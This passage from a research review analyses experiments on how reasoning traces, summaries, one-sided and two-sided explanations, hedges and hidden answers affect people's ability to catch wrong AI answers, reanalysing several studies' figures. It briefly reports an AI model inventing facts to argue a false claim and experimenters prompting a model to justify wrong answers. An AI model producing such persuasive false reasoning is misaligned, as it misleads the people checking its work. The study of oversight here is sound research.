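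Hedges can help people reject an AI's wrong answers when they appear on those answers and not on correct ones. In one condition of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add hedges to all 36 of the AI's wrong turns and none of its correct ones. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns changed little (79% to 74%). These rates correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.6 to 1.1.

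When the researchers placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, rather than an answer key that a working system would not have, the system hedged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18.4 points on correct turns overall. Neither change was statistically significant, and people distinguished correct turns from wrong ones about as well as without the hedges.

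## Reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided explanations on exam problems

A reasoning trace can contain signs of doubt, such as a restart or a second attempt at a calculation. Summaries and post-hoc explanations usually leave these out. Palod and colleagues compared how well people judge the same model's answers when they see its trace, other supporting text, or neither.

### How the experiment worked

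The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of questions from the Indian entrance examination described earlier. The researchers recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five groups. Every rater saw DeepSeek R1's final answers to eight problems, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation and a two-sided explanation. Raters judged whether each answer was correct and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

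Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied at random. The fixed problems make the groups easier to compare but give a few texts a lot of weight. Half of each group's judgments of wrong answers are about the same two answers, so an unusually good objection to one of them would affect a quarter of those judgments.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the summaries. For the one-sided explanation, the researchers told DeepSeek V3 to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the two-sided version, they asked it for reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect. Each side could be up to 250 words long, which was the limit for an entire one-sided explanation, so the two versions differ in length as well as balance. The reasoning trace was usually longer than either and appeared above the answer, which may also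 matter.

In one example, R1 correctly works out that an integral equals π²/4 − 2. In its trace, R1 recalls a symmetry rule, considers whether the rule always holds, proves it, carries out the calculation and rechecks the conditions. The summary gives the rule and the result, but replaces the steps where a mistake would be most likely with the phrase "the necessary calculations". The one-sided explanation gives a tidy derivation. In the two-sided explanation, V3 has no real mistake to point out when arguing against the answer, so it lists slips that someone could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate result. An attentive reader could take such hypothetical objections as a sign that the answer is right. When an answer is wrong, there is a real mistake to point out, although V3 may not find it.

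### Which answers raters accepted

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
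| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

The values in the d′ and c columns were calculated from the pooled percentages using the signal detection formulas. Raters who saw only the answers could barely tell correct ones from wrong ones. With the trace, they accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. With the two-sided explanation, they accepted 7 points more of the correct answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. Sensitivity was about the same with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, but raters who saw the trace were more willing to accept answers, whether correct or wrong.

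Even a d′ of 0.57 is low. It corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, when guessing would give 0.5.

The one-sided explanation produced the strongest bias towards acceptance and the highest false-positive rate, which fits the earlier experiments with post-hoc explanations. But sensitivity was also higher than with no explanation, so the table shows more than a shift in bias.

### Where the paper's claims and its tables differ

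Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative". They conclude that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures for the trace do not support this, because raters who saw it accepted more correct answers without accepting more wrong ones.

They also state that only the two-sided explanation led raters to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. But the summary also did both, raising acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 66.0% and lowering acceptance of wrong ones from 54.2% to 51.0%. The trace did too, although its 0.2-point difference on wrong answers is negligible.

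"False trust", the paper's term for the false-discovery rate, was highest when raters saw only the answer. This contradicts a third claim, that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. A footnote acknowledges the result and suggests that the answer-only raters knew too little to judge an answer alone. If so, the explanations helped the raters who saw them. The one-sided explanation did raise the false-positive rate, from 54.2% to 58.0%, but the paper reports no significance test for this or any other difference.

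As further evidence for the two-sided explanation, the researchers note that raters who saw it accepted 57.3% of the answers, close to the 50% that were correct. But raters who saw no explanation accepted the same share, and their accuracy was close to chance, so an acceptance rate near 50% does not show that raters accepted the correct answers.

One printed score seems to contain an error that affects the ranking. The F0.5 score combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) with recall (another name for the hit rate), and gives precision more weight:

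F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The paper reports a score of 0.589 for the trace and 0.606 for the two-sided explanation. But the trace's reported precision (57.9%) and recall (76.0%) give a score of 0.608. With that correction, the two conditions have nearly equal scores, and their accuracy is the same (60.4%).

### How much could be chance

The pooled figures imply that 24 raters, not 25, contributed data on answers with no explanation and on answers with two-sided explanations. Each acceptance rate comes from only 96 or 100 judgments, and the difference between any two rates has a margin of error of about 14 points. The false-positive rate differs by 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations, and by 7 points between two-sided explanations and no explanation. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

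The increases in acceptance of correct answers with the trace (15 points) and the one-sided explanation (14 points) are barely significant at the 5% level without adjustment, and would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The true margins of error are also wider than calculated, because each rater supplied eight judgments and some people are more trusting than others. The difference in d′ between the trace and no explanation is 0.41, with a margin of error of about 0.5. The difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation is 0.04, so the study gives no basis for preferring either on sensitivity. Detecting differences of this size would take a much larger sample.

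### What raters already knew

Before seeing R1's answer, raters said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows the share of their judgments that were right, with the number of judgments in brackets. These counts were calculated from the paper's rounded percentages and overall totals.

| Shown with the answer | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
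|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

Palod and colleagues designed the experiment around people who cannot solve the problem, but raters said this described them for only 43% of problems. On those problems, raters were most accurate with the trace and had the lowest false-discovery rate (43.9%, compared with 45.9% for the two-sided explanation). Palod and colleagues still recommend two-sided explanations for such users, after comparing them mainly with summaries. The two-sided explanation did best when raters thought they might solve the problem with more time. Perhaps some knowledge of the subject helps raters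 weigh the arguments, but the differences are too small to establish this.

Raters who could not solve the problem were close to guessing when they saw the one-sided explanation. They accepted about 65% of the wrong answers and 72% of the correct ones. With the reasoning trace, they accepted 51% of the wrong answers and 70% of the correct ones.

The figures in the first column are mostly based on a few judgments. The paper says that traces and summaries seem most helpful to people who know the problem, but the trace figure comes from only 11 judgments, seven of them correct. Raters who saw only the answer did slightly better than those who saw the summary.

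That column also shows that raters in the answer-only group claimed to know the solution to 18% of their problems, compared with 6% to 12% in the other groups. The explanations cannot have caused this difference, because raters made these claims before seeing them. Raters who claimed to know a solution usually judged the answer correctly without help, which raised the answer-only group's average and may have hidden some of the explanations' benefit.

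When the problems that raters claimed to know are excluded, raters who saw only the answer accepted 52% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.15. Sensitivity stays at 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the two-sided explanation, and both differences from the answer-only group become statistically significant (p about 0.01) if each judgment is treated as independent. This is the study's best evidence that traces and two-sided explanations help raters. But the reanalysis was unplanned and ignores the similarity between judgments by the same rater, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

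The researchers also could not rule out that some participants looked up answers or consulted another AI system. Outside help would make participants look more capable than they were. If it was equally common in every group, it would also make differences between the explanations harder to detect.

### Texts that raters found helpful

After judging each answer, raters said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces. The trace came from the model that produced the answer, but a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards. People's sense of understanding how a model reached its answer is therefore a poor guide to where the text came from.

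The one-sided explanation also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper's percentages imply that raters found it helpful for 84% of correct answers and 82% of wrong ones, compared with 62% and 51% for traces. The 11-point gap for traces is within the margin of error, but it would make sense if traces read less smoothly when a model has difficulty with a problem. Palod and colleagues did not test which features of the traces raters relied on.

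Raters who found a trace helpful accepted 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 53% and 22%. The researchers conclude that people get worse at detecting wrong answers as explanations become more convincing. But raters judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called the trace unhelpful because they had just rejected the answer. Two-sided explanations showed a much weaker link between helpfulness and acceptance. Raters who found them helpful accepted 73% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. An explanation that argues both ways can help someone reject an answer, so a helpful rating is a weaker sign that the rater accepted it.

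### If the AI were usually right

Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because false trust is rare when an AI is nearly perfect, which makes every explanation seem to work well. Their false-discovery rates therefore need recalculating for a more accurate system. With p for the share of answers that are correct, H for the hit rate and F for the false-positive rate, the formula is:

false-discovery rate = (1 − p) × F / ((1 − p) × F + p × H)

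The next table covers a system that is right 95% of the time, assuming that raters accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. The last two columns give the number of errors raters would be expected to make in judging 1,000 answers, 950 correct and 50 wrong.

| Shown with the answer | False-discovery rate, AI right 50% | False-discovery rate, AI right 95% | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
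|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% | 4.5% | 27 | 376 |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 3.7% | 27 | 238 |
| Reasoning summary | 43.6% | 3.9% | 26 | 323 |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 4.0% | 29 | 247 |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 3.5% | 23 | 307 |

The ranking stays the same, because at a given AI accuracy the false-discovery rate depends only on the ratio of F to H. But the gap between the best and worst conditions shrinks from 6.4 percentage points to 1.0. A rater who accepted everything would have a false-discovery rate of 5%. Raters who saw the two-sided explanation would reduce this to 3.5%, but they would also reject almost a third of the correct answers.

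At a given sensitivity, more cautious raters also have a lower false-discovery rate, because a stricter threshold lowers the ratio of F to H. If the raters who saw the trace had been as cautious as those who saw the two-sided explanation, they would have accepted about 68% of correct answers and 46% of wrong ones. Their false-discovery rate in the original experiment would then have been 40.3%, slightly below the 40.9% for the two-sided explanation. The lower rate that the paper reports for two-sided explanations is therefore due to the greater caution of the raters who saw them.

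Whether more caution is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy and how much harm each kind of error does. When half the answers were wrong, raters who saw two-sided explanations accepted 7 fewer of every 100 wrong answers than those who saw traces, but rejected 7 more of every 100 correct ones. If these rates held at 95% accuracy, raters would reject about 19 more correct answers for each wrong one they avoided accepting. That could be sensible when an error might injure a patient, but wasteful for homework.

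These figures depend on the uncertain assumptions that people would be as suspicious of a more reliable system as they were of this one, and that its errors would be as easy to spot.

### Arguments on both sides of a claim

Palod and colleagues modelled their two-sided explanations on an earlier fact-checking experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge 20 claims, half of them true. Crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia material to fool other people. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, received ten relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, said whether the claim was true and explained why. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. For the two-sided version, it argued once that the claim was true and once that it was false.

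Si and colleagues report how often people judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right and when it was wrong. A person who is right 35% of the time when the verdict is wrong has followed it the other 65% of the time, so one can also calculate d′ and c for agreement with the verdict from these results.

| Shown with the claim | People's accuracy, verdict right | People's accuracy, verdict wrong | d′ | c |
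|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

(Sensitivity is above zero even in the first row because claims that ChatGPT got wrong also tended to be harder for people.)

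The two-sided explanation raised accuracy by 21 points where the one-sided verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where the verdict was right. Both changes were statistically significant, but sensitivity hardly changed, so the benefit came almost entirely from people agreeing with ChatGPT less often. Because ChatGPT's verdicts were usually right, overall accuracy was lower with two-sided explanations, at roughly 69% compared with 74% for one-sided ones. At these rates, one-sided explanations lead to more correct judgments whenever the AI is right more than 60% of the time.

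This experiment cannot show that arguing both sides caused the change, because only the one-sided explanations included ChatGPT's verdict. People who read two-sided explanations may have agreed with the verdict less simply because they could not see it. The exam-problem study kept the final answer visible in every condition, and its false-positive rate was 11 points lower with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. That difference could be a real effect of the opposing argument, but it could also be sampling error.

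People's written reasons suggest how two-sided explanations can work. In about 42% of cases, people chose the side that seemed stronger. In another 27%, both sides supported the same conclusion. For example, when ChatGPT was asked to support a false claim that only one original sled prop from *Citizen Kane* existed, it wrote that there had been more than one. At other times it argued the wrong side well by inventing facts. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. A more capable model might accidentally contradict the false claim less often, and people would then lose one of their best clues.

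People showed higher sensitivity with the passages than with either kind of explanation, but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation. When an explanation accompanied the passages, people again accepted more of the wrong verdicts. The difference was not significant, but Kim and colleagues saw the same tendency when they added explanations to source links.

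### Comparing the AI's answer with an alternative

A much larger experiment found that contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences. A simulated AI recommended the right exercise in 71.4% of cases. The analysis covered 628 people, some of whom worked without AI help.

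The one-sided explanation gave the reasons for the AI's recommendation. The contrastive explanation also named an exercise that "many people" would choose and explained why the AI's choice was better. For example, the contrastive explanation for a 62-year-old who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility said that resistance training might build more muscle, but recommended pilates because it was better for flexibility. A statistical model trained on earlier participants' choices supplied the alternative, and GPT-4 wrote the text.

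When the recommendation was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time with either explanation. The comparison involved about 260 people, and its confidence interval makes a difference larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation unlikely. Over-reliance was also similar when the researchers chose the alternative at random (54%) and when participants chose first and the explanation then argued against their choice (59%).

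Part of the 58% may not be reliance, because some participants would have chosen the same wrong exercise without help. The researchers made the AI's errors believable by having it recommend the wrong exercise that people were most likely to pick anyway. But the wrong recommendations did mislead people, since those who saw them were right on only 14% of these problems, compared with 29% for people without AI help.

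This result does not contradict the exam-problem study, because the explanations served different purposes. A two-sided explanation gives the rater reasons why the AI's answer may be wrong. The contrastive explanation included another option and one possible advantage of it, but always concluded in favour of the AI's recommendation. Taking account of a likely objection in this way may make an argument more persuasive than ignoring the alternative would.

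When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the main contrastive condition was always another wrong exercise, and usually a worse one, so someone comparing the two would reasonably choose the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues think this is a likely reason over-reliance did not fall, and suggest testing explanations in which the alternative is better than the AI's suggestion.

Contrastive explanations did help participants learn more about choosing exercises. When participants later judged five new cases without help, those who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had worked without AI help. But while the AI was advising them, those who saw contrastive explanations followed its mistakes just as often.

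## Showing, delaying or withholding the final answer

Every rater in the exam-problem study saw DeepSeek R1's final answer, whatever text came with it. An interface can instead show the reasoning first and the answer afterwards, or show only the reasoning. The rater has a different task in each of these two displays and in the two more familiar ones, which show the answer alone or the answer with reasoning.

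Suppose a coat costs $40 after a 20% discount, and an AI system is asked for the original price. The right answer is $50, but the system says $48.

A rater who sees only the answer can check it against the question. If the question asks for the original price of a coat that costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the AI answers $48, the rater can take 20% off $48. That leaves $38.40 instead of $40, so the answer is wrong. A rater who doesn't do this calculation may still make an estimate close to $48 because of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a figure they have already seen.

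Suppose a coat costs $40 after a 20% discount, and an AI explains that 20% of $40 is $8, so the original price was $48. Showing the reasoning with the answer lets the rater look for the mistake, which is taking 20% of the sale price instead of the original price. Showing the answer also makes it easier to notice reasoning that leads to a different figure. But if $48 looks about right, the rater may hardly read the steps. Park and colleagues' participants reported fewer errors when the verdict was correct.

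Showing the reasoning first lets raters form a view before the AI's answer can influence it. This helps only if they do form one, and the reasoning often reveals the answer. For example, a rater who has just read that 20% of $40 is $8 can guess the final answer.

If the answer is never shown, the rater has to finish the problem, which may expose the mistake. But the rater may also add $8 to $40, get $48, and trust the result more because they worked it out themselves. Researchers also can't calculate a hit rate or false-positive rate in the usual sense, because the rater has no answer to accept or reject. They can count how often the rater's own answer matches the one the reasoning led to, but some raters would have made the same mistake without seeing the explanation.

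### A full trace before a hidden answer

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much*, tested three of these displays in a preregistered experiment. The 559 participants in the United States each solved ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They had to send the AI at least one message about each problem, in a chat window beside it, before moving on, and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. They then chose their own answer, so the experiment measured how well people solve problems with AI help, not whether they accept or reject what the AI says.

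One group saw only the AI's final answer. A second saw a short summary of the reasoning, followed by the answer in the same message. The third saw a full reasoning trace and then an optional button marked "Final Answer". The researchers hoped this pause would lead people to settle on a tentative answer of their own. They chose the problems so that the AI was right on five of the ten.

| | Answer only | Full trace, answer behind a button | Summary with answer |
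|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, 1–5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The researchers predicted that both kinds of reasoning would raise scores. The summary made no significant difference, and the group with the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than either of the other groups.

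The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is the cleanest in the study, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw the answer immediately. People who saw the summary trusted the AI about a fifth of a point more and found it more interesting and enjoyable to use, but they solved no more problems. The margin of error on the difference in scores is about 0.3 problems, so a large benefit is unlikely.

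Participants in every group greatly overestimated their scores, even though the researchers had promised them an extra 40 pence if their estimate matched their score. Overestimation was greatest with the full trace, but the table shows that this group's estimate was almost the same as the answer-only group's, so the difference comes from its lower score. The trace, or something else about that condition, therefore made participants solve fewer problems without noticing, rather than making them think they had solved more.

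Confidence in individual answers was also poor. The researchers calculated a Brier score for each participant:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The average scores were 0.289 for the bare answer, 0.342 for the full trace and 0.296 for the summary. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, which is better than the average in any of the three groups.

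Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed using the system and took this as a sign that they were doing well. When their statistical model included both enjoyment and trust, only enjoyment clearly predicted overestimation. But participants rated both after estimating their scores, and the study did not randomize enjoyment, so people may have enjoyed the session more because they believed they had done well. In the model, enjoyment also accounts for the summary's entire effect on overestimation, but that effect (0.22 problems) was not statistically significant.

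### Lower scores and over-trust

A lower score can come from over-trust or from failing to use the AI's correct answers. Suppose the answer-only group solved 95% of the problems the AI got right and 29% of those it got wrong, which would give the group's actual score of 6.18. The full-trace group could have scored 5.46 by solving just as many of the problems the AI got right but only 14% of those it got wrong, because the long trace led them into more mistakes. They could also have reached that score by solving 29% of the problems the AI got wrong but only 81% of those it got right, because they misread the trace or never looked at the answer. The researchers don't report separate results for the AI's right and wrong answers, and the total scores fit both explanations equally well.

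They lean towards the first, writing in their discussion that people with the full trace performed at the level of the AI alone, as one would expect if those people copied it. Yet the paper's own test puts this group significantly above the AI's score of five, and copying would also be consistent with pressing the button quickly and ignoring the trace.

The study also had no group that worked without AI. Participants in all three conditions beat the AI's score, but nobody knows how many problems they would have solved by themselves.

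### What changed along with the trace

The full-trace condition differed from the others in at least three ways besides the reasoning itself. It used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that exposes its full traces, because GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning. The text was also far longer, and the answer stayed hidden until the participant pressed the button. Any of these differences, alone or in combination, could have lowered the scores.

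Choosing problems on which the two models scored equally only partly controls for the difference between them. The scores cover the answers the models gave in the researchers' checks, but participants could also ask follow-up questions. If GPT-5 gave better replies when someone questioned its answer, the groups that used it would have had an advantage unrelated to how the interface displayed the reasoning.

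Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They argue that the button should, if anything, have helped, because it gave people time to think before the AI's answer could anchor them. If so, the results understate the harm from the trace. But the button could also have hurt performance, because the AI was right on half of the problems, and a participant who didn't press it missed a correct answer that everyone in the other two groups received automatically.

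The researchers do not report how often participants revealed the answer, and participants hardly mentioned the button in their comments. The questionnaire may have encouraged them to press it, since it included a question after every problem about how well the reasoning matched the model's final answer. Most people may therefore have revealed most answers, in which case the condition tested showing the reasoning first and the answer later. If many did not, the condition also partly tested showing reasoning with no answer, and the published averages combine the two situations.

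The researchers sorted participants by how they said they had used the AI, which gives some evidence of whether people used the pause as intended. With the full trace, 38 of 183 (21%) described forming their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's, as did 54 of 189 (29%) with the summary. About 36% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group mostly took their answers from the AI. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither is evidence that hiding the answer made people more independent. Nineteen people complained that the trace was too long or confusing, and some asked the AI to shorten it, which roughly recreated the summary condition.

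People's descriptions of their own carefulness warrant some caution. Participants who said on a separate questionnaire that they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.18).

Session times don't suggest that participants read the full traces closely either. Sessions averaged 51 minutes with the full trace and 59 with the summary, even though the summary was much shorter. Part of that gap may come from a difference in how quickly the two models replied.

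### Delaying the reasoning instead of the answer

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the answer on screen and varied when the reasoning appeared. Each of the 68 participants asked an AI system six set factual questions and decided whether to accept its answers. One group saw the reasoning together with the answer, another saw it after a short delay that depended on the reasoning's length, and a third had to click a button to see it.

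Participants accepted 89% of the answers when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% when it came after a delay and 88% when they had to ask for it. Neither acceptance nor trust differed significantly between the formats.

This is weak evidence that timing makes no difference. Each participant saw only one format, so each group had just 22 or 23 people. The margin of error on the difference between any two acceptance rates is about 9 or 10 percentage points, and a difference that large would matter to anyone designing a system. The researchers had calculated that 48 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but with groups this small, comparisons between people are much less precise than comparisons of the same person's responses. Acceptance was also already close to 90%, so no format could have increased it much.

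The study did find that the reasoning's content and tone affected acceptance. Each participant saw several versions of the reasoning. Acceptance was 94% with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. It was 96% when the AI said it was certain of its reasoning, 91% when it didn't mention certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt.

These figures provide little evidence about over-trust. In Sun and colleagues' example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed version of its reasoning first places Miami in California, then says the city is on the Atlantic, and ends with the same correct answer. A participant who accepts that answer despite the reasoning has made no mistake, and one who rejects it has turned down a correct answer because of a bad argument.

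Participants' comments support the idea that an answer gives readers something to check the steps against. Several noticed that the reasoning did not match the answer, and one became "more wary" because the answer seemed right but the reasoning supported a different one. Without the answer, they would have had to notice a conflict within the reasoning.

### A recommendation with and without a narrative

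*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that included people who worked without AI, a group that Fernandes and colleagues left out. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovation proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners, and the proposals were real entries to a 2024 global health equity competition run by MIT Solve, an innovation programme.

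The evaluators made 3,002 decisions. Those who saw recommendations agreed with the AI more often, especially when it advised rejecting a proposal. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding narratives increased agreement further but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with narratives did not. The 2025 abstract, by contrast, reported that decisions were better with narratives than without AI. Both versions conclude that the narrative added nothing useful to the recommendation.

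The most detailed figures come from a second-hand account by the technology consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. It reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations, and 54% of the time in the group that did not. Agreement in the last group was coincidental, so the effect of the advice is the extra 21 points. If nobody moved away from the AI's view after seeing it, the recommendation changed almost half of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it.

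If overall agreement with the AI was about the same with and without a narrative, the narrative cannot have made people more compliant in general. They agreed more often when the AI advised rejection, so they probably agreed less often when it advised passing a proposal, which would mean a general shift towards rejection. Okoone's description of the errors fits this. With narratives, evaluators advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but they turned down substantially more that the experts would have advanced. This resembles the changes in response bias in earlier experiments, except that here the text made people more likely to reject proposals.

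In this setting, an evaluator who follows the AI's wrong advice to reject has over-trusted it, because they have accepted a wrong answer even though their decision is a "no". Wright reports that narratives suppressed what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly goes against the AI. The researchers think evaluators let persuasive text replace their own checking.

One piece of evidence for this mechanism is that evaluators agreed more with narratives that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. But when a proposal has obvious faults, it is easy to write a persuasive rejection, and also easy for an evaluator to reject the proposal without help. Some of the link between persuasiveness and agreement could therefore come from the proposals rather than the narratives.

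"Wrong" here also means departing from the opinion of a panel of four experts, just as in Park and colleagues' study it meant departing from annotators' moral consensus. Nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have succeeded. The experiment also had fewer participants than the roughly 400 described in its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study, provides more direct evidence that explanations displace checking. Participants who saw explanations with the AI's advice looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. But they did not accept more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions. An explanation may direct the reader to the entry that matters, so looking at the plan less is not always careless. Warren and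 colleagues saw a similar substitution when people had documents to check.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Fernandes and colleagues' button rests on the hope that people will think for themselves if the AI's answer comes later. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea before reasoning models existed, in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who had to make meals lower in carbohydrates by replacing an ingredient. They used cognitive forcing designs, an idea from research on medical decisions, to interrupt the habit of going straight to the recommendation. One design had people make their own choice before seeing the AI's, one showed the AI's suggestion only on request, and one made people wait for it.

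People using these designs followed the AI's wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They also liked the designs less and gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses interfaces by user ratings would tend to drop the most effective ones. The benefit was greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people who most need an interruption may gain the least from it.

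Later results are less encouraging about asking people to commit to an answer first. In the 2025 exercise experiment, this did not reduce over-reliance, but the AI's explanation gave reasons against each participant's own choice, which may have cancelled the benefit of committing. In the hiring experiment, people who committed first still made less use of their extra knowledge when they saw the AI's reasoning.

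Committing first may also make people stick to a wrong answer, as most did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. The method also does little for raters who cannot solve the problem. If someone who has no idea how to evaluate an integral has to enter a guess, they learn almost nothing from comparing it with the AI's answer.

### Explanations without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) came closest to testing the fourth display. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* reports three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. In the first, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before deciding. They made better decisions than people without help but learned nothing about nutrition. In the second, people decided first and then saw the recommendation and explanation, with the same result. In the third, people saw only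 an explanation and had to draw their own conclusion from it. They made better decisions and also learned about nutrition.

The researchers suggest that people had to engage more deeply with the explanation because it no longer came with an answer they could copy. This fits the idea that a visible answer gives readers a reason to skip the steps. The result also suggests that having people commit to a choice first does not have the same effect as leaving the answer out, since people in the second experiment did this and still learned nothing from the explanation.

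The result does not easily extend to persuasive wrong explanations. Reading an accurate nutritional fact closely and working out what follows from it is useful, but if the fact is false, the same effort may lead someone confidently to a wrong choice. In the coat example, the reader who follows the AI's reasoning most carefully arrives at $48. The extra effort protects only readers who also check whether the 20% applies to the right price.

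The explanations also differed from reasoning traces. A short statement about an ingredient can leave the conclusion open, but a model's reasoning trace on a multiple-choice question usually discusses the options by name and rules them out until one is left, so removing the last line would do little to hide the answer.

### Separating the answer from the reasoning

None of these experiments compares the same model-written reasoning with and without its final answer. Fernandes and colleagues also changed the model and the length. Sun and colleagues never hid the answer, and every narrative in the innovation experiment came with a recommendation. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations left out ChatGPT's verdict but also changed the argument.

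The experiments show that a bare answer can influence people a great deal. In the innovation experiment, the recommendation alone raised agreement from 54% to about 75%. In Danry and colleagues' study of headlines, the AI's true-or-false label influenced belief more than the explanation did. Hiding the answer could therefore remove much of the AI's influence, as long as the reasoning doesn't reveal it.

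Less influence on raters would help when the answer is wrong and hurt when it is right, and the evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger. The exam-problem study tested the effect of adding reasoning to an answer, so it doesn't show how raters would have judged the reasoning alone, or whether seeing the answer helped them use the reasoning.

How the answer's visibility interacts with the style of the reasoning is also an open question. Polished text might mislead people more when the answer is hidden, because they have only the reasoning to judge. It might also mislead them less, if having to finish the problem makes them notice a missing step they would otherwise overlook in smooth prose. An experiment could test this by combining two styles of reasoning with a visible or hidden answer. The researchers would have to remove every mention of the favoured option from the reasoning,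 show everyone the edited text, and add the answer back for half of them. If they edited only the version without an answer, the two groups would be reading different arguments.

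## Finding planted errors in the reasoning

Park and colleagues planted errors in moral arguments, where people can disagree about what counts as a mistake. Other researchers have planted errors in mathematical, logical and factual reasoning, and compared ways of presenting the steps.

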